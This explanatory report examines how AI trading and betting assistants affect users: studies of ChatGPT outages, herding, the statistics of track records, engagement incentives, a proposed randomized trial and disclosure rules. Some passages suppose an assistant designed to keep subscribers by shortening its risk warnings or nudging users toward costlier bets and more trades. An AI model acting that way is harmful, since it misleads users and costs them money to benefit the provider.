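Robinhood earns money on event contracts both as a broker and through Rothera, its own exchange. Its revenue was about one cent per contract in the third quarter, based on the number traded reported in EconoTimes' *Robinhood Event Contracts Reach 16.4 Billion as Crypto Volume Falls* (2026). If the customer pays the whole cent, it is 2% of the price of a 50-cent contract and 10% of a 10-cent one.

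On the earnings call, Robinhood's chief financial officer, Shiv Verma, also described a deal with Crypto.com and OG.com. Robinhood started with 1% of their shares and can receive up to 10%, depending on how far the cooperation goes over the next few years. If the increase depends on how many trades Robinhood sends them, Robinhood has another reason to promote event contracts.

A subscription seller such as Monster.bet collects its monthly fee whether or not the user bets. It needs users to stay, which should give it a reason to want them to win. The best evidence on what keeps people using an AI investing tool comes from *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.7 million questions about shares put to one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Users were more likely to return after concise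 answers and after answers whose trading signals pointed in the right direction. They were less likely to return after answers that were long or full of references, according to Li in *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*.

So providers seem to benefit from accuracy, at least when users can check it quickly. But a signal can be right by luck, and users would presumably reward luck as readily as skill. The finding about long answers is more worrying, because it would give a company that designed its assistant to keep subscribers a reason to shorten the list of risks.

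An AI company that bills by the token charges the user for every price check and every long deliberation, even when the agent decides not to trade. A broker paid per trade earns nothing from an agent that monitors the market overnight without trading.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

People who use ChatGPT may trade more because they were already keen traders, so comparing them with non-users proves little. Unexpected outages offer a better test because they take the tool away from everyone at once, usually for technical reasons unrelated to the stock market. Researchers can compare trading during an outage with trading at the same time on other days.

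In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. During the outages, trading volume in American shares fell roughly 10% below its usual level. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, Chong reports that the drop did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage. This delay suggests people were using ChatGPT to research trades and placing the orders themselves.

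Trading volume fell more for companies that had released news that day. It also fell more among institutions than among private investors, so ChatGPT may have widened the professionals' advantage. In Koziatek's account of earnings calls, by contrast, private investors were catching up. Both could be true if chatbots helped private investors read transcripts and also helped professionals with several harder tasks.

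*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), a later study by Xiaoxue He of Lancaster University, covers only private investors. It uses 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, which lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. Public trading records don't name the buyer or seller, so He identified private investors' trades by their prices, because market makers usually fill these orders at a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. For 2,340 companies, He compared each five-minute interval in an outage with the same interval on the five previous trading days.

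During outages, retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%, or about four of the 65 trades in a typical interval. Excluding company news, major economic announcements or very short outages barely changed the results. The estimated effect on the day before each outage, when there should be none, was not statistically significant, but for the number of trades it came very close to the loosest threshold economists normally use. With only 21 outages, some of the measured drop could be due to chance.

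A 5.6% drop in trading across all private investors implies a much larger drop among those relying on ChatGPT at the time. If they normally made a fifth of all retail trades, they must have cut their trading by 28%. He thinks the true effect is larger still, because some users probably switched to Gemini or Claude.

But the effect on a whole year's trading could be much smaller, because some trades may only be delayed. Someone who wanted ChatGPT's view of an earnings report at noon could wait until it was working again and trade at three. The outages are good evidence that people use ChatGPT when they trade and trade less when it is down, but weaker evidence that it adds many trades in the long run.

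### Many users, one model

If thousands of people ask the same model whether to sell a share, many may get the same answer and trade in the same direction at the same time, which economists call herding. Their mistakes then don't partly cancel out, as independent mistakes do when one person sells too early and another buys too late. Users who all sell at once push the price down and get less for their shares.

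He found several signs of this. Share prices moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern explained about 21% of price movements within an industry on ordinary days but 14% during outages, and across the market it fell from 17% to 11%. Volatility also fell by about 9%, and the market-wide part fell most, by 27.5%. A measure of disagreement among investors rose, though He inferred disagreement from unusual trading volume, an indirect measure of what people believe.

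He then checked how prices moved after private investors traded. If people sell because they have learned something, the price should stay down, and if they are overreacting, it should recover. On ordinary days, after heavy selling by private investors, prices fell slightly further over the next few minutes and recovered within three to five days. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, and He concludes that ChatGPT leads people to overreact together.

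That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Most of the differences between outages and ordinary days are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. Retail buying also showed no such reversal. Shares that people bought during outages did worse over the next three days than shares they bought at other times, as one would expect if ChatGPT helped people choose. He considers selling the better test, because people can sell only what they already own and so think harder about it.

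The direct cost of herding to each user was tiny. Effective spreads, which measure what traders actually pay, were 4.4% narrower during outages, a saving of less than a tenth of a cent per share on a two-cent spread. The larger worry is that many users' assistants could all recommend selling at once in a falling market, and the 21 outages provide no evidence about that.

### Better-informed trading or too much of it

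Cheng et al. and He both found that during outages each trade moved prices less and prices fluctuated less overall, but they explain this in opposite ways.

Market makers protect themselves from better-informed traders by adjusting prices more sharply when they suspect such people are trading. If these traders drop out, each trade should move the price less. Cheng and colleagues therefore conclude that ChatGPT had been helping people trade on good information. They also found that trading with its help made share prices more informative in the long run. He attributes the calmer prices to the absence of herding.

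An event from before chatbots helps to choose between these explanations. On 16 May 2017, Yahoo suddenly closed a free service that let software download share prices in bulk. Many private investors had used it to search for patterns, much as an agent with a data subscription might now. *Tech-Enabled Financial Data Access, Retail Investors, and Gambling-Like Behavior* (Havakhor, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that in the month after the closure, retail volume in shares that active private investors favoured fell by 8.6% to 10.5% relative to other shares. Institutions' trading didn't change.

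The trades that Yahoo's users stopped making seem to have been bad ones, because the purchases that private investors still made predicted later returns better than before. Spreads on the favoured shares widened by 5% to 8%, as usually happens when poorly informed people leave a market and market makers can no longer profit easily from them. Spreads narrowed during ChatGPT outages, so the trades that disappeared then were probably better informed than those that Yahoo's users stopped making. This favours Cheng and colleagues' explanation but doesn't rule out He's, in which private investors went back to buying after falls and selling after rises during outages, giving other traders someone to trade with.

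The effect of Yahoo's shutdown largely faded when the researchers looked at a four-month period, probably because people had found other sources of data.

Havakhor and colleagues also ran an experiment with 282 people, recruited mainly through investing forums on Reddit. Participants had an imaginary $3,000 to invest for a month in 100 real companies with disguised names, and the best performers won small cash prizes. Everyone could look up companies one at a time, and a randomly chosen group could also download the price history of all 100. That group invested more, lost more and became more overconfident.

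The extra data was accurate and still hurt them, but past prices are about the least useful thing a private investor can study, and most people ask chatbots for something else. In 78% of the questions in Ecker and colleagues' data, people asked the AI to put information together, such as explaining why something had happened or comparing two companies. When people asked more questions about a company, trading in its shares was unusually heavy and signs of informed trading were stronger. These are only correlations. Questions rose and fell with news coverage, which makes people trade with or without AI. Li says the study can't establish whether anyone became a better investor.

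He also cites a study by Even-Tov and colleagues of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, the correlation between investors' holdings rose and their portfolios became more volatile, but their risk-adjusted performance didn't change. ChatGPT may have been helping Italians diversify without helping them beat the market, which is consistent with the tests of its advice.

An assistant can make a user's trades better informed and still leave the user worse off, if they trade more as a result. Suppose someone makes ten trades a year that on average break even before costs, and each costs 0.2% of the account, so they lose 2% a year. An assistant then improves the trades so that the average one gains 0.1% before costs and loses 0.1% after them. If the user still makes ten trades, the annual loss halves to 1%. If they like the assistant so much that they make 30, the loss rises to 3%,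 and the broker earns about three times as much from them as before.

Evidence that trading has become better informed therefore suggests that prices have become more accurate, and perhaps that the professionals who use ChatGPT most effectively have benefited. It doesn't show that private investors have gained. Chatbots probably improve some retail trades, but nobody has yet shown that the improvement is larger than the cost of the extra trades.

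### Points, parlays and people at risk

Unlike ChatGPT, an assistant from a company that profits from trading might be designed to increase it. The closest evidence on how design affects trading comes from a trial of trading apps by Ontario's securities regulator, the OSC (2022), which tested whether game-like features make people trade more often. It gave 2,430 people $10,000 each in play money and a simulated trading app, and randomly varied the app's features. People who received points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than the control group. Others saw a list of the most traded shares and were 14% more likely to trade those shares.

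People may trade more freely with play money than with their savings, so the effect in a real account could be smaller. But an assistant could encourage trading more subtly than points do, by praising a trade, suggesting another one or mentioning what other customers are buying during a helpful conversation. No published trial seems to have tested this. OSC's *Gamification Revisited* encourages trading platforms to run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen customers different versions of an app, and to measure how the differences affect customers' results. Technology companies run such tests constantly, but usually to see which version people use more.

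FanDuel's betting assistant, AceAI, makes it much quicker to build parlays, the most expensive kind of bet. FanDuel doesn't appear to have published what share of AceAI's betslips are parlays, or whether AceAI's users place more parlays than they used to.

Even a modest shift toward parlays would be valuable to the company. Suppose a customer puts 30% of their stakes on four-toss parlays and the rest on single tosses, at the odds used earlier. If an assistant raises the parlay share to 40%, the customer's expected loss rises by about 15% on the same total stakes. An assistant could also shift customers toward single bets, since AceAI offers only single bets during live games.

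A chatbot can also collect information about a customer that betslips don't contain. But AceAI refers customers to help only if they say they are in trouble. Most customers in trouble won't say so, and a sportsbook's software would have to find them by looking for signs such as rising deposits, betting through the night or larger stakes after losses.

Software of this kind produces many false alarms. Suppose 2% of customers are in serious trouble, and the software detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. About three-quarters of the people it flags would not be in serious trouble. That many false alarms may be acceptable if flagged customers only get a friendly message, but not if their accounts are closed automatically.

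Rising deposits and frequent betting are also common among a sportsbook's most profitable customers. The sportsbook could use the same prediction to decide who needs a break or who should get a free bet. There seem to be no public results on whether AceAI's warnings lead anyone to seek help or bet less, or on how AceAI affects parlay betting.

### What market totals leave out

He lists the lack of account-level data among the main limits of the outage study. The study also has no record of what people asked ChatGPT or how it answered. It covers only one chatbot and only stocks that private investors trade actively.

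Market totals combine trades by people asking about pensions with trades by people asking which options expire tonight. If a tool raises retail volume by 5.6%, everyone may be trading slightly more, or about one investor in eighteen may be trading twice as much. These possibilities have very different consequences for users. When the investors Barber and Odean studied went online, a tenth of the households accounted for much of the increase in trading.

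Robinhood's own figures allow a rough estimate of how often its agents trade. Customers had made over $1.6 billion in trades through agentic accounts, according to Finder, and the accounts held just over $250 million in late October. If $250 million of the trades were first purchases with newly deposited money, the remaining $1.35 billion would be enough to sell and replace $675 million of holdings. That is 2.7 times the October balance in about five months, or more than six times a year. Barber and Odean's online investors replaced their holdings about once a year.

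The true rate is probably higher, because the accounts started empty and held less than $250 million for most of that time. It could be lower if customers withdrew a lot of money, or if Robinhood counted option trades at the value of the underlying shares.

Even at six times a year, the agents may not have caused any extra trading. Keen traders were probably the first to open these accounts, and some may have moved their usual trading into them. To find out, a researcher would need Robinhood's records of each customer's trades, costs and returns across all their accounts, before and after they started using an agent.

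## How to measure whether users end up better off

Even complete account records would show only what users earned with an assistant. To judge the assistant, a researcher also needs to know what the same people would have done and earned without it. A user who lost $300 with an assistant is better off if they would otherwise have lost $500, and a user who made money is worse off if they would otherwise have made more. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the assistant over the same period, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it from similar people who didn't use it.

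### Better picks and bigger stakes

A bettor's result for the year is the average result per dollar staked, r, multiplied by the number of dollars staked, V. An assistant can change both. If 0 marks the year without it and 1 the year with it, the change in the result is

r₁V₁ − r₀V₀ = (r₁ − r₀)V₀ + r₁(V₁ − V₀)

Here (r₁ − r₀)V₀ is the gain from better picks on the old stakes, and r₁(V₁ − V₀) is the gain or loss on the extra stakes. The extra stakes lose money on average if the bettor wins less than 52.4% of bets, the break-even rate.

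An assistant can improve a user's bets and still leave the user worse off if they bet more. Suppose a bettor wins half their bets at standard odds and stakes $1,000 a year, for an expected loss of about $45. An assistant raises the win rate to 51%, which cuts the expected loss from 4.5 cents per dollar to 2.6, but the bettor enjoys using it and now stakes $2,000. The better picks save $19 on the first $1,000, but the second $1,000 adds an expected loss of $26, so the total expected loss rises by $7 to about $53.

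The benefit disappears once stakes have been multiplied by the old loss rate divided by the new one. In this example that is 4.55/2.64, or 1.72, so stakes can grow by 72% before the benefit is gone.

| Win rate with the assistant | Expected loss per $1,000 staked | Growth in stakes that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | $36 | 27% |
| 51% | $26 | 72% |
| 51.5% | $17 | 170% |
| 52% | $7 | 525% |

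These figures leave out the price of the assistant. A subscription of $5 a month comes to $60 a year, about three times the $19 that the better picks save.

Winning may lead people to stake more. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports on research into nearly 25,000 Australian bettors in which winners placed larger bets and losers bet at longer odds. If an assistant's users react the same way, a small improvement in accuracy will tend to lead them to stake more.

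The same formula works for traders, with the amount traded in place of the amount staked. Tests of AI stock picks measure r, and the studies of ChatGPT outages measure V. Nobody seems to have published both measurements for the same users.

### How long a record has to be

A bettor who really wins 54% of the time makes money, but takes years to prove it. Suppose a test should wrongly pass a break-even bettor no more than 5% of the time, and correctly pass the 54% bettor 80% of the time. The number of bets it needs is

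n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 52.38% and p₁ is 54%. The answer is about 5,900 bets, or more than 11 years at ten bets a week. A stricter version, which also allows for the bettor being worse than break-even, needs about 7,500.

After 500 bets, about 22% of bettors with a true win rate of 54% will be behind, while about 15% of people who pick by coin toss will be ahead. A larger edge takes fewer bets to detect, about 2,200 for a 55% bettor and 260 for a 60% bettor, but hardly anyone wins 60% at standard odds. Parlays take many more bets to assess because a few large wins decide the result. Estimating the return on parlays of four coin-toss bets takes about 11 times as many bets as it does for single coin-toss bets at the same precision.

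Scoring an agent's forecasts instead of its profits removes some of this noise. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) subtract an agent's Brier score from the market price's score on the same questions, so a positive number means the agent forecast better than the market. They calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 about four times as many. But both edges are very large. Even an agent that always knew the exact probability would have an edge of 0.02 only if prices were typically 14 cents wrong. If prices were typically 3 cents wrong, its edge would be about 0.001, which would take thousands of forecasts to detect.

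Profit also depends on many things besides forecasting. In an experiment that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite, six leading AI models traded real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%.

Another kind of luck affects a trading agent's record, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through three periods of the American stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's chance choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A customer whose agent beat a friend's by five points can therefore conclude almost nothing about either agent.

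Wang gets more information from each run by comparing every decision with the same decision applied to a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant return beyond what the agent's exposure to the market and to styles of share explained.

### Picking the best of many

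If 1,000 people each choose 100 bets by tossing a coin, the best record among them will probably have about 66 wins. At standard odds, that is a profit of 26% on the money staked. Someone who sees only that record could easily mistake the person who holds it for an expert.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out the size of this effect for trading strategies. Suppose someone tests N independent strategies on one year of prices, and none has any skill, so that each one's true Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) is zero. The best ratio they should expect to find is roughly

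(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Z⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For ten strategies the answer is 1.57, for 100 it is 2.53 and for 1,000 about 3.26. Buying and holding shares managed less than 0.4 in the 20-year test described earlier. Longer records help, because the expected best ratio falls with the square root of the number of years. But even with five years of prices, a person who tries more than 45 strategies is almost sure to find one with a ratio of 1 and no skill.

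AI agents make it easier to find strategies that look profitable only by chance, because they can run many tests quickly. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, points out that an agent refining a strategy in a loop may run dozens of backtests before its owner sees any results. Gencay built a system that records every attempt and requires stronger results as the number of attempts grows, then had two AI models propose up to 100 strategies per search. None passed all the checks, while simple buy-and-hold portfolios did. Counting attempts doesn't catch every fault. When Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used future prices, it had an implausible Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed the statistical tests.

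The same arithmetic applies to the Claude Portfolio and the six others from its firm. If seven portfolios had no skill, moved independently and typically ended a year about 20 points above or below the index, the best would on average be about 19 points ahead of the index after six months. Real AI portfolios hold many of the same shares, so the gap between them should be smaller, but the Claude Portfolio's lead is well within that range.

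Choosing the winners on one set of results and judging them on another helps separate skill from luck. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) does this for Polymarket accounts that bet on when an event will happen. Of 13,241 accounts, 7.8% made a profit from timing that was significant at the 5% level. Luck alone could produce up to 5%, and the study estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts had real skill. Among accounts selected on the earlier half of their bets, 22.5% still had a significant profit from timing on the later half, compared with 9% of the others. So some of the selected accounts had skill, but more than three-quarters failed the second test.

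Another approach is to reverse the direction of an account's trades at random, event by event, and count how often the randomized trades would have earned as much. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) uses this method and classes 29% of Polymarket accounts as lucky winners, who together took 69% of all gains. Skilled winners and market makers made up less than 3.5% of accounts. If a provider advertises its most successful users, their gains are therefore mostly due to luck.

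### Does enjoyment make up for the loss?

A financial loss doesn't prove that an assistant has harmed a user, because the user's enjoyment should count too. Someone who pays $80 for a concert is $80 poorer and may be happy about it. The gambling industry describes betting in the same way. "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option," says David Forman of the American Gaming Association, its trade group, quoted in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025). In that paper's experiment, over 80% of the bettors agreed that betting makes games more enjoyable to watch. An assistant could even leave users better off while increasing their losses, if it made the hobby more fun.

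Betting losses differ from the price of a concert ticket because most bettors don't know how much they can expect to lose. Brown and colleagues model a bettor who chooses how much to stake based on the winnings and enjoyment they expect. In their model, overoptimism and poor self-control both lead the bettor to stake more without making betting more valuable to them.

The entertainment value of betting can justify some betting but less than a person actually does, as a made-up example shows. The first dollar a person bets each week brings 20 cents of enjoyment, and each further dollar brings slightly less, until the hundredth brings none. The person believes they will break even, so they bet $100. They get $10 of enjoyment and lose $7.50, at the average loss rate in the Stanford experiment, so they are $2.50 better off than if they had never bet. But each dollar after about the first $62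 cost them more than the enjoyment it brought. If they had known the average loss and stopped there, they would have been $3.91 better off than if they had never bet.

It is hard to establish how much real betting comes from error. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2021) found in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* that signs of poor numeracy and other biases statistically accounted for 43% of American lottery purchases, so enjoyment could explain much of the rest. In their model, the big multi-state lotteries increase welfare overall but may harm heavy spenders.

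*Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets*, a survey experiment in Brazil by Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, found that bettors expected to get back about R$1.75 for every R$1 they bet, when the regulatory benchmark was R$0.85. Information about returns lowered those beliefs by 28% to 37%, but it reduced the share of a windfall that people would bet by only 2.1 percentage points. Even a 37% cut brings R$1.75 down to only about R$1.10, so the typical bettor would still have expected a profit. The small change in betting therefore isn't strong evidence that people bet for fun and don't much care about the odds.

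Some people enjoy a bet more because they think they will win, and Brown and colleagues count this as real enjoyment. An assistant that told users their true chances would save them money but might take away some of that enjoyment.

### Why engagement is a poor guide

Technology companies usually infer what people want from their behavior. If customers open an assistant more often and stay longer, the company concludes that they like it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this inference can be wrong even when a company cares only about its users' happiness.

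In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. The deliberate side of the user gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item the chance that it wants to go on is q. The impulsive side simply wants one more, with probability p, whether or not the deliberate side is finished. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after snacks that are hard to put down. Each item also uses up time worth W. A visit then has an expected length of

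1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its expected value to the deliberate side is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this value is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8. Without moreishness, the user looks at five items and gains 2.5. If the company changes the content so that p rises to two-thirds, visits lengthen to seven items and the gain falls to 0.5. If p rises to three-quarters, the user quits altogether. If the company instead raises q to six-sevenths by making the content interesting for longer, visits also lengthen to seven items, but the gain rises to 3.5. An experiment that measures only visit length would give the same result for both seven-item cases.

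Kleinberg and colleagues developed their model with social media in mind, but it also fits the impulse to place one more bet well. Session length can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse, because a product may take longer to give people what they came for, such as a chatbot that needs six messages to give a one-line answer.

The model is probably too optimistic for betting and trading. Users in the model correctly judge the average value of a visit, so they leave once visits do more harm than good. An overconfident bettor overestimates that value and may keep coming back at a loss.

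Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people about how long they wanted to stay on a platform and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. The gap is an estimate of moreishness, the platform's tendency to keep people longer than they wanted. A sportsbook could ask customers on Monday how much they want to stake that week, then compare their answers on Sunday with what they staked.

### A trial that could settle it

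The most reliable way to estimate how users would have done without an assistant is to give access at random. A broker could invite customers to sign up for one, then give a random half access immediately and the rest a year later. Everyone in the trial would have wanted the assistant, so a difference between the groups couldn't be explained by keen traders choosing to use it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on AI investment advice with customers of a large European savings bank, which shows that financial firms can do this kind of research.

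If the assistant is open to everyone, the company can send invitations or free months to a random group. The comparison must include invited people who never used the assistant, because those who did are self-selected. Suppose the invitation leads half of the invited customers to start using the assistant, and the invited group loses $10 more per person than the others. If the invitation had no other effect, using the assistant cost the customers who started because of the invitation about $20 each. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service staff, reports a larger effect from using the assistant than from having access to it.

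People in the comparison group, who don't get the assistant, should keep their usual tools, including search engines and general chatbots. *The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, found that those who had a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. Taking chatbots away from the comparison group would therefore not show whether a customer should add this product to the tools they already use.

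The trial would have to be large. If users' yearly results typically vary by $2,000, detecting an average difference of $100 takes about 6,300 people in each group. Robinhood has roughly 200,000 agentic accounts and could manage that, but academics would struggle to recruit enough people. Brown and colleagues' advertisements reached 545,197 people and yielded 444 bettors, and a trial with 444 people could detect only a difference of more than $500. The trial should also run for many months, because thousands of users who follow the same pick have the same good or bad luck.

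The main outcome should be net return, after all costs, across all of a person's accounts. If researchers track only one account, a user who moves their trading into or out of it appears to have started or stopped. Researchers should also record risk. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, randomly gave 400 Korean employees either aggressive or conservative AI advice on a hypothetical pension. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the portfolios the employees chose. The aggressive advice raised both expected return and risk, with no detectable change in return per unit of risk. In a rising market, the aggressive advice would have looked better if researchers had measured only returns.

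Averages can hide what happens to most people, so the trial should report medians too. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) studies buyers of crypto tokens linked to AI investment agents. Holders of one token, Truth Terminal, gained $84 on average, but the median holder lost a cent and more than half lost money. Across 11 such projects, the top 1% of winners took 81.4% of the gains. The agents' own funds were $34.3 million ahead while the token holders were $191.7 million behind, which is a good reason to measure the customers' money rather than the agents'.

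The median result barely changes if a few people lose their savings, so a trial should report results for heavy users separately. In Britain, the top 5% of bettors supplied 64% of sportsbooks' revenue in 2023, according to research cited by Brown and colleagues. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would include only about 50 such bettors per group, so it should recruit more of them. It should also classify people by how much they bet before the trial, since an assistant might turn light users into heavy ones.

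Kalshi's election markets show how different the groups can be. Crane and Strumpf sorted traders by their number of trades.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return on money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

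These traders made a small combined profit when every dollar is counted equally, but about 95% of them belonged to groups that lost more than 9% of the money they traded. An exchange could truthfully publish the small profit as its customers' average return.

Skill may matter as much as activity. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial that gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners access to a GPT-4 assistant. The trial found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. If trading assistants work the same way, they could help the few users who already trade well and hurt the rest.

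Activity is easy to record, and separating it from the result per dollar shows why users gained or lost. To measure calibration, the app can occasionally ask users how likely a bet is to win. The usual measure groups the answers by stated probability, squares the gap between the average answer and the actual win rate in each group, and averages the squared gaps, weighted by group size. A user who says 70% each time and wins 52% of the bets has a gap of 18 points, or 0.0324 when squared. If the gap grows among people with the assistant, the assistant is making them overconfident, and the trial can detect this long before their losses become statistically clear.

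Signs of harm include borrowing to bet, depositing more money right after a loss, and trying and failing to stop. The researchers should decide in advance how much of this would end the trial early.

At the end of the trial, researchers can ask users how much they value the assistant, including their enjoyment of it. They first tell each user how the assistant changed the results of people like them, compared with people who didn't have it, which users can't learn from their own accounts. They then offer a series of choices between another year of access and a cash payment, and carry out one choice at random so that users have a reason to answer honestly. Brown and colleagues used choices of this kind to measure how much bettors valued an incentive to bet less. Bettors in that study already remembered their past results, so showing users only their own results wouldn't be enough.

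## Disclosure duties: loss rates, track records and claims about AI

A company that ran such a trial could keep the results to itself if they were bad. Regulators already limit what some financial firms can withhold or claim. European brokers must publish how many of their CFD customers lose money, American investment advisers face limits on how they advertise performance, and American regulators punish false claims about AI. These rules show what regulators could require a provider of trading agents to tell its users, though they weren't written with such agents in mind.

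### The European loss-rate warning

The EU's securities regulator set out how brokers must calculate and display their loss rates on contracts for difference (CFDs) in a notice on temporary measures (ESMA, 2019). National regulators have since replaced those measures with their own. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA reminds firms of their obligations under CFD product intervention measures* (2026) reports that the national rules probably also cover many perpetual futures, a newer kind of leveraged contract.

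Every three months, the broker checks each retail account that had a CFD open in the previous 12 months. It adds up the account's profits and losses on CFDs over those 12 months, including those on positions still open, and subtracts all fees and commissions. If the total is negative, the account lost money. Deposits, withdrawals and gains on other products don't count.

Suppose a broker has 1,000 retail accounts, and 200 of them held no CFD during the year. If 560 of the other 800 lost money, the broker must publish a loss rate of 70%, not 56%. A customer who made €50 on trades and paid €60 in costs counts as having lost money.

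The broker must print this figure on its website with a warning that leverage can lose people money quickly. The text must be at least as large as most of the text around it. A very short advert may carry only the loss rate and a link to the full warning. Brokers with no CFD customers in the past year use an industry range of 74% to 89% instead.

This method makes it hard for a broker to flatter its record, because it can't leave out fees or customers who quit. But the loss rate doesn't measure how much people lose, and it tends to rise with the number of trades, as in the earlier coin-toss example. A broker whose customers barely trade could therefore publish a better figure than a cheaper broker whose customers trade more.

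For an AI assistant, the disclosed loss rate would have to cover only the assistant's own users. Robinhood's agentic accounts belong to about 0.7% of its customers. If 90% of those customers lost money and 60% of the others did, the company-wide loss rate would be 60.2%, and nobody could tell from it that the agents' users were doing worse.

A person also has to see the warning. A customer who trades through an outside agent may never open the page that shows it. The broker could show the warning when the customer connects the agent, and again when the customer lets the agent trade without approval.

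### Advertised track records

Since November 2022, investment advisers registered with the SEC, the American securities regulator, have had to follow its Marketing Rule, which limits what they can say about performance. An advert that gives a return before fees must give the return after fees just as prominently. For most portfolios, it must show returns for the past one, five and ten years, or for the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter. An adviser can't pick out a flattering period or a few profitable recommendations if the resulting advert isn't fair and balanced.

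The rule is stricter about hypothetical performance, which includes backtests and the returns of model portfolios that nobody held. An adviser may advertise such figures only if it has procedures to ensure they are relevant to the intended audience's finances and aims, and if it explains the assumptions and risks behind them. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said advisers generally couldn't meet these conditions in adverts aimed at a mass audience.

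The SEC's first case under the rule, in August 2023, was against Titan, an adviser that sold its services through an app. Titan had advertised an annualised return of up to 2,700% on a crypto strategy, based on three weeks of hypothetical results. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, repeated all year, produces that figure. By the same arithmetic, Qwen's 22% gain in the two-week Alpha Arena contest comes to more than 17,000% a year.

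Applying the ban on selective results to AI portfolios would be valuable. A firm that runs seven portfolios and advertises only the best misleads readers about what they can expect, even if every number is correct. Showing the results of all seven, from the day each started, would largely solve the problem.

Backtests of language models need more than the usual explanation, because the training data may include information about the prices being predicted. A useful disclosure would give the date the model's training data ends and count only results after that date. It would also state how many strategies the firm tried before choosing one.

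An adviser can also get into trouble for what it doesn't tell clients. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, notes that the SEC charged BlueCrest Capital with failing to tell clients that an algorithm managed a significant part of their money and performed worse than the firm's human traders. A provider would be making a similar omission if it knew that customers who use its agents do worse than its other customers and didn't disclose this. But BlueCrest managed its clients' money, whereas a broker could argue that it only hosts an agent that the customer controls.

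A subscription service that recommends football bets isn't giving investment advice, so the Marketing Rule doesn't apply to it. It can advertise a winning month without showing the rest of the year, as long as it doesn't break the general law against deceptive advertising.

### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) settled cases with two advisers over claims about AI. Delphia had said from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the AI capabilities it claimed. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely claimed to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and to offer expert AI-driven forecasts. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

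*'AI washing' meets marketing rule, as SEC fines two advisers* (Wallace, 2024) connects the cases to the Marketing Rule, which forbids untrue statements of material fact in adverts. "AI washing" here means falsely claiming to use AI in an investment strategy. Robinhood's agents do run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that does use AI can truthfully advertise it and leave customers to assume that the AI will make them money.

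The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, has acted against that second claim. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against Ascend Ecom, which had told customers its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The FTC alleged that the scheme took at least $25 million from them. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI over claims about how much buyers of its business software could earn.

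In January 2023 WealthPress, which sold trading recommendations, agreed to pay about $1.7 million in refunds and penalties to settle FTC charges over its earnings claims. The case didn't involve AI, but a seller of AI bet picks that promised a monthly profit could face the same kind of case.

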